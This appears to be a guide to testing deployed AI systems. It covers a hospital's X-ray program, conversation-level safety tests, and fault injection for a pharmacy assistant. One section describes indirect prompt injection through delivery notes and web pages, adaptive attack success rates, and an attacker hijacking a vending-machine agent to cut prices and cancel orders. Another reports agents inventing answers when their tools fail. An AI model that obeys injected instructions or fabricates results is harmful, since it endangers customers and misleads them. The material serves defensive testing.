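Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, went through most of these steps with real patients' images. It was considering a commercial program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and planned to use it for triage, so that radiologists would read the abnormal images first. If the program missed an abnormality, the patient would wait longer for a radiologist. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) tested the program in *The Challenge Dataset*.

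The developer reported that the program flagged 95.9% of abnormal images (its *sensitivity*) and left 93.4% of normal images unflagged (its *specificity*). The researchers tested it on 250 recent images and 160 that they selected because they might be difficult or because missing them might be dangerous.

To decide how many images of each kind they needed, they first set the minimum sensitivity they would accept. They then calculated how many images would give a program with about 95% sensitivity at least an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it exceeded that minimum. For critical findings the minimum was 80%, which required 37 images, rounded up to 40. A program tested on 40 such images passes if it misses no more than three.

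| Kind of image | Images | Lowest sensitivity accepted | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 250 | 85% | 75.2% | 66.8–82.4% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 80% | 52.5% | 36.1–68.5% |
| Collapsed lung, with a chest tube | 20 | 80% | 60% | 36.0–80.9% |
| Collapsed lung, no chest tube | 20 | 80% | 60% | 36.0–80.9% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 70% | 50% | 27.2–72.8% |
| A single finding | 20 | 70% | 50% | 27.2–72.8% |
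| Poor image quality | 40 | 60% | 80% | 56.3–94.3% |

By these intervals, the program didn't reach the required level on any kind of image. It missed about one in four abnormalities on the recent images, while the developer's figure implied about one in 24. Its specificity was 82.9%, also below the reported value. Three comparison models, which the researchers trained on public collections of X-rays, had even lower sensitivity on the recent images and on critical findings.

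The sensitivity levels are open to objection. The researchers accepted a lower sensitivity for critical findings than for recent images because they expected critical findings to be harder to detect. But a missed emergency does more harm than an ordinary miss, however hard it was to see. A stricter level is harder to test in practice because it takes more images, and by the same calculation, requiring 90% would have taken 203 images of critical findings.

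Some of the selected kinds of image were easier than expected. The program did about as well on blurred or badly positioned images as on recent ones. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a program can learn to look for the tube instead of the collapse, which is a known shortcut. This program found 12 of 20 collapsed lungs with a tube and 12 of 20 without, so there was no sign of the shortcut, though groups of 20 would reveal only a very large difference. Images with a single abnormality were hard, probably because several abnormalities give the program several chances to flag an image.

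The researchers called the 250 recent images "random", but they took the latest ones in the database. The hospital group handles about 40,000 studies a year, so 250 is probably two or three days' work, and a wave of winter infections or one badly adjusted machine could have shifted the result. The 75.2% is a strong reason to doubt the developer's 95.9%, but it is weaker evidence of how the program would perform over a year.

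Half of the 40 critical findings were the latest emergency-department images that a radiologist had marked as critical. The researchers picked the other half to include less common conditions. The published results combine the two halves, so 52.5% isn't an estimate for the critical findings that the hospital usually sees. The confidence interval accounts for random variation but not for the choice of conditions. The selected sets also contained almost no normal images, so a program that flagged every X-ray would have scored 100% on most of those sets.

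A radiologist on the team then reviewed individual errors and found that all four models had missed an obvious pneumomediastinum, air trapped in the centre of the chest, which can indicate a surgical emergency. The hospital could not have learned from an average score that it needed to check for this. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that an error this serious may call for more tests of the same kind, retraining, or a change in how the hospital uses the program. The commercial program correctly flagged the X-ray of a patient with sickle cell disease, but this was less reassuring than it looked because none of the models detected the bone changes typical of the illness.

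These results describe programs from 2022, and products on sale now may do much better or fail on different images. The findings about the effort needed to build the set will probably hold for longer. The researchers estimated that radiologists who set aside suitable images during their normal work could collect over 80% of the set in six months and 96% in a year. The rest, including some unusual and critical findings, would take up to three years.

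### Hospital practice since then

Professional bodies now ask hospitals to do some of their own testing. The *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, issued in 2026 by the American College of Radiology (ACR) and a society for imaging informatics (SIIM), covers "local acceptance testing". ACR's summary tells hospitals to run these tests before deployment and to keep a list of every AI tool they use, with its version and intended use. In Europe, the *ESR Essentials* recommendations advise hospitals to test a product locally, even if it has the CE mark required for sale there, using images that were not used to develop it. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) describes the steps in order: a test on the hospital's stored data, a limited trial, full deployment and continued checks.

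Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, mostly give advice about representative evidence. Their minimum standard for hospitals without data scientists includes a representative local test set. They also mention enriched sets, with the correct answers coming from expert review, laboratory results or later scans. They think establishing those answers could be a bottleneck, because nobody can review every case in full after launch, and they suggest sampling the cases on which the program and the radiologist disagree.

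Those disagreements are an easy source of new challenge cases, but they don't reveal errors that the program and the radiologist share. If both miss a small tumour, they agree, and the case never enters the sample. The tumour may be discovered only when the patient returns with symptoms, which is why Awais and Rehman also include known safety incidents.

### Testing whole conversations

Unlike an X-ray, which is a single input, a conversation can go wrong gradually. Many tests of language models miss this because they send one prompt and grade one reply. Anthropic published advice on the problem on 13 November 2026. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety test can cover benign requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug.

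Anthropic argues for longer tests because a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In one of the company's examples, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. The choice between single prompts and conversations can also change which model looks safer. Cisco attacked 15 models both ways and got different rankings, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

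The pharmacy's customers will rarely try to deceive anyone, but the same thing can happen by accident. A father asks how much paracetamol to give his feverish four-year-old daughter. Two messages later he mentions that she had some at lunch, and then that her grandmother gave her a cold remedy, which also contains paracetamol. The assistant could respond sensibly to each message and still let him give her too much.

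Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so that the conversation can go differently each time. A conversation fails if any reply in it is inappropriate. This is stricter than the pharmacy's rule, which allows the assistant to correct itself before the customer has acted. The strict rule is probably better for hand-written emergencies, because a real parent may close the window after the first reply.

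But under the strict rule, longer conversations are more likely to fail. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being bad, 3.9% of four-reply conversations would fail, compared with 11.4% of twelve-reply conversations. The pharmacy should therefore set a maximum conversation length in advance and use the same maximum for every version.

Simulated customers also tend to be too helpful. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and 31 language-model simulators played the same parts. The customer-service agents scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Only 1% of turns by one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of human turns. When an agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a person typed just the name and number, while GPT-4o wrote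 a polite full sentence.

For the pharmacy, this could hide the failures that matter most. A simulated father will probably state his daughter's weight and the strength of the syrup, whereas a real one may write "she had some earlier, is that ok". Asking the simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. When the Carnegie Mellon team tried this in a small test, using instructions based on its own findings, the simulator's realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It is safer to take the customer's messages from real chats where possible, and have telephone staff read a sample of the simulated ones.

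### Keeping cases secret and replacing them

Challenge cases, like the random sample, lose much of their value once the developers have seen them. If the questions appear online, a later model may also be trained on them, which is why Anthropic recommends new and varied test data. The Trillium researchers kept their images in the hospital group's own storage, and the program's developer had no role in designing the study. A pharmacy that tests through a supplier's servers gives the supplier its questions, so its contract should forbid the supplier from training on them.

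The pharmacy could divide its 200 cases into two halves with the same mix of types. The engineers would get one half with the correct answers, while the testers would keep the other half sealed and report only the number of errors. Suppose the assistant at first made seven serious errors on each half. If the repaired assistant makes one on the engineers' half and six on the sealed half, the engineers have mostly fixed its answers to the particular cases they saw.

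Keeping test cases secret can conflict with safety. If a sealed case shows the assistant telling a parent that iron tablets are harmless, the testers should give it to the people who can fix the problem, move it to the open half, and have a pharmacist write a sealed replacement of the same type. Engineers can learn about the sealed cases even from total scores if they see them after every small change, so the testers should run the sealed half only a few times before replacing it.

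Cases also become less useful over time, even if nobody leaks them. OpenAI finds that settings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Other cases become so easy that every new model passes them. The pharmacy can keep those to check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault, but it needs harder cases to find new faults.

Once testers replace the cases, they can't compare new results directly with earlier ones, because the new set may be harder or easier. To measure the difference, they can run the same version of the assistant on both sets. If it makes 14 serious errors on the old 200 cases and 20 on the new 200, they should compare the next version's result on the new set with 20.

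## Testing against deliberate attacks

The failures counted so far happen by accident, when the assistant gets a customer's honest question wrong. When someone is trying to make the assistant fail, how often ordinary customers send a particular message no longer matters. Suppose some odd wording makes the pharmacy's assistant reveal another customer's record. Honest customers might never type it, in which case even a huge random sample of their conversations would miss it. An attacker who found it could use it repeatedly and post it on a forum.

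The attacker may be the user or someone who never talks to the system. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or other document that the system will read while working for somebody else. The pharmacy's assistant reads customers' records, so an attacker could hide instructions in a free-text field, such as a delivery note.

Testers who only replay real attacks will underestimate how often an attacker can succeed, even if their collection is large. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks using hidden instructions, most of them from live web pages that a working AI browser had read over the previous year. The instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, when used exactly as found. An automated attacker then revised each one after every failure, for up to 64 attempts in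 all, and the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

A test against attackers should measure how much effort a successful attack takes, how many other targets it works on, and what it lets the attacker do. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune, and aims to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex.

### Effort, spread and damage

An attack that rarely works becomes more likely to succeed at least once as it is repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts.

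Published results from 2026 show how much the number of attack attempts matters. The table draws on Chen and colleagues and three other sources. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a later model's result on a test by the security company Gray Swan. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of cooperating AI agents to attack Google's Gemini models.

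| System and setting | Source | Success on the first attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, web pages | Chen and colleagues | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 |
| GPT-5.5, web pages | Chen and colleagues | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | VentureBeat | not given | 57.1% within 200 |
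| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | VentureBeat | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | The Decoder | not given | 2.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated tools | Kurakin and colleagues | not given | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 |

These figures don't fit a fixed, independent chance of success on each attempt. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, 30 attempts would almost always produce at least one success, yet about a fifth of the attacks on its graphical interface were still failing after 200. Some targets are much harder than others, and attackers learn as they go, so testers have to measure the success rate of long attacks by running them.

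The 34% in the Gemini result measures how often the model followed an attacker's instructions, not how often someone would have come to harm. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model, and they counted an attack as successful if it made the model take one specific action unrelated to the user's request. Most of these actions were harmless in themselves.

Attacks that work on one AI system can also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. A pharmacy that builds on a popular model may therefore face attacks that someone developed on a different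 product.

What a successful attack can do depends on the system. In Chen and colleagues' test, attackers changed Sonnet 5's answer in 40.57% of the tasks with that goal, but got it to change something such as a file or message in only 7.90% of the tasks that required this. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The lower second rate offers some reassurance to a company whose agent makes payments, but less to the pharmacy, where a changed answer about a dose could kill someone.

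### Describing the attacker

An attack result means little unless the testers state the attacker's goal, skill, access and budget. For example, the pharmacy might describe an experienced security tester who wants to obtain another customer's record. The tester has an ordinary customer account and help from a current AI model, sees only the assistant's replies, and is limited to two working days and about 300 messages. The pharmacy might also describe a relative who shares a family account and adds a note to the record to change the advice someone else receives. The relative needs less skill and has better access, so if the tester's attacks fail, that is little evidence that the relative's would.

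Dziemian and colleagues, for example, describe precisely what access attackers had in their competition. Each attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email. They could read the conversation up to that point, knew which action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had used but not the tools' full descriptions. In nearly all the scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. An attacker who can respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

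An attacker's skill can greatly change a test's result. OpenAI recreated the competition's test and used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, to attack GPT-5.1. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in a small share. Skill varied among the humans too, and Dziemian and colleagues think a few experts had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results. The practical reason for using the strongest attackers available is that weak attacks "do little to inform us" about how susceptible a system is, according to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*.

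### Why a campaign counts as one trial

An *attack campaign* is one complete attempt by a tester or team to make the system fail, however many inputs it takes. Kaur argues that each campaign should count as a single trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages and chooses each one based on the last reply, the messages are not independent tests. To get a second trial, the testers must start again with a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and carry nothing over from the first.

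Suppose the pharmacy commissions 20 campaigns of 300 messages each, and none obtains another customer's record. A manager who counted messages would have 6,000 clean trials and an upper bound of 0.05% per message, equal to the chain's tolerance for serious errors. Counting campaigns gives only 20 clean trials, and the formula for clean results then gives an upper bound of 14% per campaign. At that rate, if ten attackers of the same skill worked separately, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would obtain another customer's record.

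Keeping campaigns separate takes care, because shared notes can make attacks much more effective. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started with no record of what had worked before, but in only 5% when the attacker could save its successes and use them in later scenarios. Real attackers share what they learn, so the pharmacy should also let some of its testers work together for several weeks. That exercise may find more weaknesses than 20 separate campaigns would, but it counts as one trial.

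The same caution applies to successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a higher count may only reflect one attack repeated many times. If the pharmacy's testers reported 400 successful messages, the engineers would need to know how many different faults those messages exploited, since all 400 could exploit the same one.

### Trying the attack on weak and sound systems

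A failed campaign might mean that the system is sound or that the attack was no good. Kaur's way to tell these apart is to find out how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be weak, *q*₁, and against one known to be sound, *q*₀. Each clean campaign then provides

log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)] bits

of evidence that the system is sound, where one bit doubles the odds.

In Kaur's example, a good attack procedure succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. A failed attack is therefore nine times as likely if the system is sound, which gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of evidence in its favor. A test with a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if a weak system failed on 0.1% of prompts and a sound one on 0.05%.

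If the procedure instead succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as likely against a sound system as against a weak one, which is 0.58 bits of evidence that the system is sound. Five clean campaigns give 2.92 bits, less than one campaign with the better procedure. If both rates were 90%, a failed attack would provide no evidence. The success rate against weak systems is the same in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much evidence a clean result provides.

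Poor grading can make an attack appear to succeed against a sound system. An assistant under pressure may invent a customer and a list of medicines, and a careless grader would record a disclosure. The pharmacy could make a sound copy of its assistant by removing all access to other customers' records, so that any "disclosure" from it must be a false alarm. For the weak copy, the engineers could remove the safeguards and leave the access in place. If the engineers also fill the test database with fictitious customers, the graders can check whether a disclosed record came from it.

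Estimating these rates also takes a fair number of campaigns. If the procedure succeeded in 9 of 10 campaigns against the weak copy, the true rate could be as low as 55%. At 55%, with *q*₀ still at 10%, a clean campaign would be only about twice as likely from a sound system as from a weak one, instead of nine times as likely.

The choice of weak system also matters, because an attack that works on a very weak system may still miss a subtler weakness. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 83 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries when it attacked a copy of itself, but in none when it attacked Gemini 4 Argon. Argon still had weaknesses, since it succeeded in 13 scenarios when it attacked its own copy with the same query limit. The pharmacy's weak copy should therefore have the kind of fault that its engineers could plausibly have left in.

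Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build weak reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The numbers in Kaur's example are illustrative, and even its "sound" system falls to one campaign in ten. Three clean campaigns could multiply the odds that a system is sound rather than weak by 729, because they only need to rule out a system that nearly always falls. Establishing how low the attack success rate must be takes far more campaigns, and even 20 clean ones still allow a rate of 14%.

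### When success rates can be compared

A company choosing between two models will want to compare their *attack success rates*, the share of attacks or attack goals that succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The rates must stand for quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They find that AI researchers often make mistakes similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

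Chouldechova and colleagues examined one study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The first figure was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, 392 tries give it a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also took a set of supposedly harmful requests and repeated each one 50 times without changing it. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Other researchers had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, though with a different judge, so the elaborate methods may have added little.

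The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks on three small models in two ways. A keyword check, which counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. When a language model instead checked the replies for specific and convincing content, the rate was 2.7%. In 31 of 50 selected replies, one of the models had only translated the request back into English.

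Using the same judge for both systems doesn't remove the problem, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on one system and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, it will report an attack success rate of 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the other system, it will report 46%, and that system will look safer only because the judge's error rates differ.

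A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. In the Cisco study mentioned earlier, attacks over several turns succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% of the time with it on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. A buyer who relied on the lower figure but ran the model without reasoning would face about twice the risk they expected.

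These differences explain how one model can have two very different published attack success rates. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.93% against Sonnet 5 in its own browser test without safeguards, while Chen and colleagues reached 30.66% with their adaptive attacker. Both figures could be correct. Anthropic's test is still useful for comparing models that faced the same attacks. In that comparison, the rate fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5.

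A low failure rate may also show only that a model has been trained against a particular attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models since GPT-5.3. To choose between two suppliers, the pharmacy should have the same new testers attack both models with the same budget and permissions, and let them adapt their attacks to each model separately.

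### Limiting what a successful attack can reach

After 20 clean campaigns, the pharmacy could pay for more, but lowering the upper bound from 14% to 1% would take 299 clean campaigns in total, or nearly 600 working days at two days each. If the true success rate were 1%, a hundred attackers would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's safeguards stopped every attack in 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5. The same formula would give an upper bound of 2.3% only if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, and nobody can draw such a sample.

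The pharmacy would do better to limit what the assistant can do. If the assistant can look up any customer's record, and only its written instructions restrict it to the signed-in customer, one successful attack could expose every customer's record. If the server instead chooses the record from the customer's login and ignores any other name or number the assistant sends, an attacker who completely controls the assistant still gets only the record they could already see.

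That protection is also much easier to test. Engineers can bypass the language model, send requests for other people's records directly to the server, and check that it refuses them all. They should also look for other routes to the records, such as memory shared between conversations. The campaigns are still worthwhile because they may reveal a route nobody thought of, and any disclosure would still block the release. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise testers for concentrating on flaws in the model and overlooking the wider system of software and people around it. In the pharmacy's case, the most dangerous fault would be in the connection to the records.

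OpenAI's trial of GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in its office shows the harm an attacker can do through an agent with wide permissions. Help Net Security reports that the attacker cut the price of one item to 50 cents, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. A fixed minimum margin and a rule that only the buyer can cancel an order would have prevented all three, even with the agent under the attacker's control. If the pharmacy later lets its assistant order refills, it could require the customer to confirm each order on a separate screen that the assistant can't operate.

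Permissions can't prevent every harm, because an assistant that only answers questions can still give dangerous advice. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by controlling who writes the text that the assistant reads. If only the chain's pharmacists can edit the drug database, and the assistant never sees delivery notes, an outsider has fewer places to hide an instruction. A customer who tricks the assistant in their own chat will mostly endanger themselves, but a relative who can add notes to a shared record could endanger someone else. The testers should therefore spend more of their remaining campaigns on attackers like the relative.

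## Testing what happens when parts of the system fail

The pharmacy's assistant can lose access to its drug database without an attack, such as when a cable fails or an engineer restarts the wrong server. It might then have to answer questions about doses for an hour without being able to look them up.

Replayed conversations almost never test what happens when part of the system fails. If the chain's website went down for an hour last March, nobody could start a chat, so the log has nothing from that hour. The testers also run the assistant with their own copy of the database, which answers every request immediately. Even with a perfect log, if the database is unreachable 0.5% of the time, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about 15 from outages.

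*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in messages between AI agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live service. Engineers therefore use *fault injection*, which means deliberately breaking a component or connection to see how the whole system behaves.

### Breaking one part at a time

The testers start by listing everything the assistant depends on, including people. For each item, they then work out what it would mean for it to be slow, silent, wrong or absent:

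| What the assistant needs | Slow | Silent | Wrong | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug database | Replies after 30 seconds | Never replies | Returns an outdated maximum dose | Returns an error at once |
| Customer's record | Arrives after the answer has gone out | Never arrives | Omits a medicine | Login service is down |
| Link to the model's supplier | Reply takes a minute | Connection hangs | Reply arrives cut off halfway | Supplier refuses the connection |
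| Duty pharmacist | Opens the chat after 20 minutes | Accepts the chat but types nothing | Sees another customer's conversation | Nobody is on shift |

Testers can simulate faults without damaging the real database by placing a small program between it and the assistant. The program normally passes everything through, but it can delay, drop or alter a reply. Testers also choose how long each fault lasts. Retrying may get past a brief timeout but not a suspended account, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of AI agents under faults, records whether retrying can work for each type of fault.

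The table lists 16 single faults, which can be paired across rows in 96 ways. The testers could begin with pairs that share a cause, such as the database and the customer records both failing in a power cut. They should also test a database failure while no pharmacist is available, because the pharmacist is the fallback for the database.

In each test, the testers record whether the assistant stops, warns the customer, hands over to the pharmacist or carries on with invented content. They need the log of database lookups to identify invented content, because "5 ml every six hours" reads the same whether the assistant looked it up or made it up. An invented dose that happens to be correct isn't a serious error by the pharmacy's definition, but the testers should count it separately because the next guess may be wrong.

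Then they restore the database, preferably in the middle of a conversation, and check whether the assistant starts using it again and corrects any wrong dose it gave while the database was down. Recovery will need more testing if the chain ever lets the assistant order refills. An order can go through even though its confirmation times out, and an assistant that places it again would send the customer twice the tablets.

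### What AI agents do when a tool fails

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six language models through 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In each run with a fault, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. The study had 1,920 runs, including 384 without a fault.

| Fault | Model treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
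|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value, no error message | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The top row is the baseline: two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% for timeouts is within ordinary variation. Only the missing tool clearly made results worse.

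The 60.4% for wrong values measures what the model changed in the simulated service, not what it told the user. The pharmacy's assistant makes no such changes, so it could tell a parent the wrong dose without affecting this score. The column on noticing problems is more relevant to the pharmacy, and it shows that the models missed about four in ten wrong values.

Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result and found no clear improvement. Using models that reason at length before acting didn't help either. They changed their plan more often after a fault than their ordinary counterparts, but they noticed fewer problems and recovered about equally often. These are older models, and current ones may notice more.

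A test that checks only whether runs finish can miss most of the damage that faults cause. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on bug reports from 1,774 public projects that connect models to tools. They ran two models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. Depending on the model and framework, 95% to 100% of runs finished when there were no faults, and 88% to 97% finished when there were. But the average score for completing the task, graded by another model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model had about six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its score fell by at least as large a proportion.

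That drop probably overstates the harm faults would do in an ordinary week. People tend to report bugs that persist, and 91% of the faults in the mix lasted until someone fixed them. The reports also show how common faults are relative to one another, not how often they occur in a working service.

Some agents gave plausible answers without evidence from their tools. Iannillo and colleagues counted 27 such runs out of 450 with faults, and 21 out of 450 with the fault injector connected but switched off. The pharmacy's testers should therefore check the lookup log in their ordinary tests too.

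The right repair depends on the fault. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded the responses of real tools and replayed them with 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, it succeeded only 30% to 40% of the time whichever fix they tried. Retrying doesn't help there because it fetches the same old data. The pharmacy could instead have its database attach the date of its last update to every reply, and use ordinary software to reject anything too old.

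Fault rates, like failure rates, depend on the unit they are measured over, such as a tool step or a whole task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each tool step. At a rate of 10% per step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9^5).

### Faults that appear only under load

A service can fail because too many people are using it, even when every part of it is running. In their *Project Iris* post of 30 November 2026, the SGLang team and the company Reflection AI described a load test of SGLang, which is software that runs language models on servers. *Where Live AI Apps Break* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) reports that the test had 64 simultaneous users and that the server's ordinary memory cleanup dropped 18.38% of the safety checks. With protected memory handling, the server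 missed none in six hours.

The danger of a missed safety check depends on what the application does when no result comes back. If it treats a missing result as a pass, nearly one check in five has no effect while the server is busy. If it holds the reply back, customers wait. The 18.38% figure comes from one configuration under one load, so it doesn't predict the rate for another service, but it shows that a safety check can fail to return a result without anything crashing. Testers who replay conversations one at a time would not see this failure.

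Load can also change what a model writes, because servers process several requests together and the grouping can slightly alter the calculation. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports that when 55 cases already suspected of this were rerun, the classification of the model's answer changed in 22. None changed under a setting that makes the calculation independent of the grouping. A separate test found no overall effect, though it could have missed a small one. The paper recommends testing refusals on the exact server settings that customers will use.

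### From an outage to a number of errors

Fault tests on their own show what happens during an outage. To find out how much harm to expect, the pharmacy also has to know how many conversations an outage will affect:

failures = exposure to the fault × failure rate during the fault.

The drug database is unreachable 0.5% of the time, which affects about 500 of the month's 100,000 conversations. The testers draw 100 questions at random from ordinary traffic, disconnect the database and grade the answers. Eight answers contain serious errors, so the estimate is 500 × 0.08, or 40 serious errors a month. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 3.5% to 15.2%, or about 18 to 76 errors a month.

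The managers tolerate 50 serious errors a month from all causes. A database that works 99.5% of the time could use up that whole allowance during the other 0.5%. The testers should also ask the same 100 questions with the database connected, to see how many of the eight errors the outage caused. (A result from overdose questions alone would need weighting first.)

The interval covers only sampling error in the 100 tests, not uncertainty in the figure of 500 conversations. Over a 30-day month, 0.5% is 3.6 hours. If those hours fall on a Monday evening when traffic is double the average, the outage affects about 1,000 conversations and the estimate rises to 80 errors. The 0.5% is also uncertain, especially if it comes from a year with one long outage.

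Faults that go unnoticed can affect many more conversations because nobody is fixing them. Suppose a nightly update fails and the database returns old doses for three days before anyone notices. About 10,000 conversations would be affected, and a serious-error rate of 0.4% would produce the same 40 errors. A test of 100 conversations with old data would find no serious errors about two times in three (0.996^100 ≈ 0.67).

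The pharmacy can reduce either number in the formula. A second copy of the database would reduce the exposure, provided the same power cut didn't stop both. Engineers could reduce the failure rate by adding ordinary software that blocks dose advice and sends the customer to the duty pharmacist unless a lookup has succeeded. If 100 new fault tests then produced no serious errors, the upper bound would be 3%, or about 15 errors a month. That assumes the pharmacist can take the extra conversations.

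### When the fallback is a person

On average, 139 customers an hour contact the assistant. If each handover takes five minutes, one pharmacist can deal with 12 an hour. If an outage sent everyone to the pharmacist, 127 people would be waiting after the first hour. Any of them could be a parent asking about iron tablets, and the last would wait more than ten hours.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says this check had worked in smaller outages. In the December outage, the requests came in a "concentrated spike", and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

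Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that the signals began failing around noon and that its cars handled the failures for some hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. Nine minutes before the suspension, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

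Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says that 63 cars were reported stopped in intersections and that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) says the fleet has more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each helper on duty. That may be plenty of helpers when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many cars need it at once.

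Several faults also occurred at once. The power cut hit Waymo's own premises, and CBS News reports that mobile service failed and cars lost contact with their base, whereas in its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, observed that some stalled robotaxis blocked others. Helpers who dealt with each car separately might therefore have been unable to clear them. A test with one car at one dark junction would have revealed none of these problems. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

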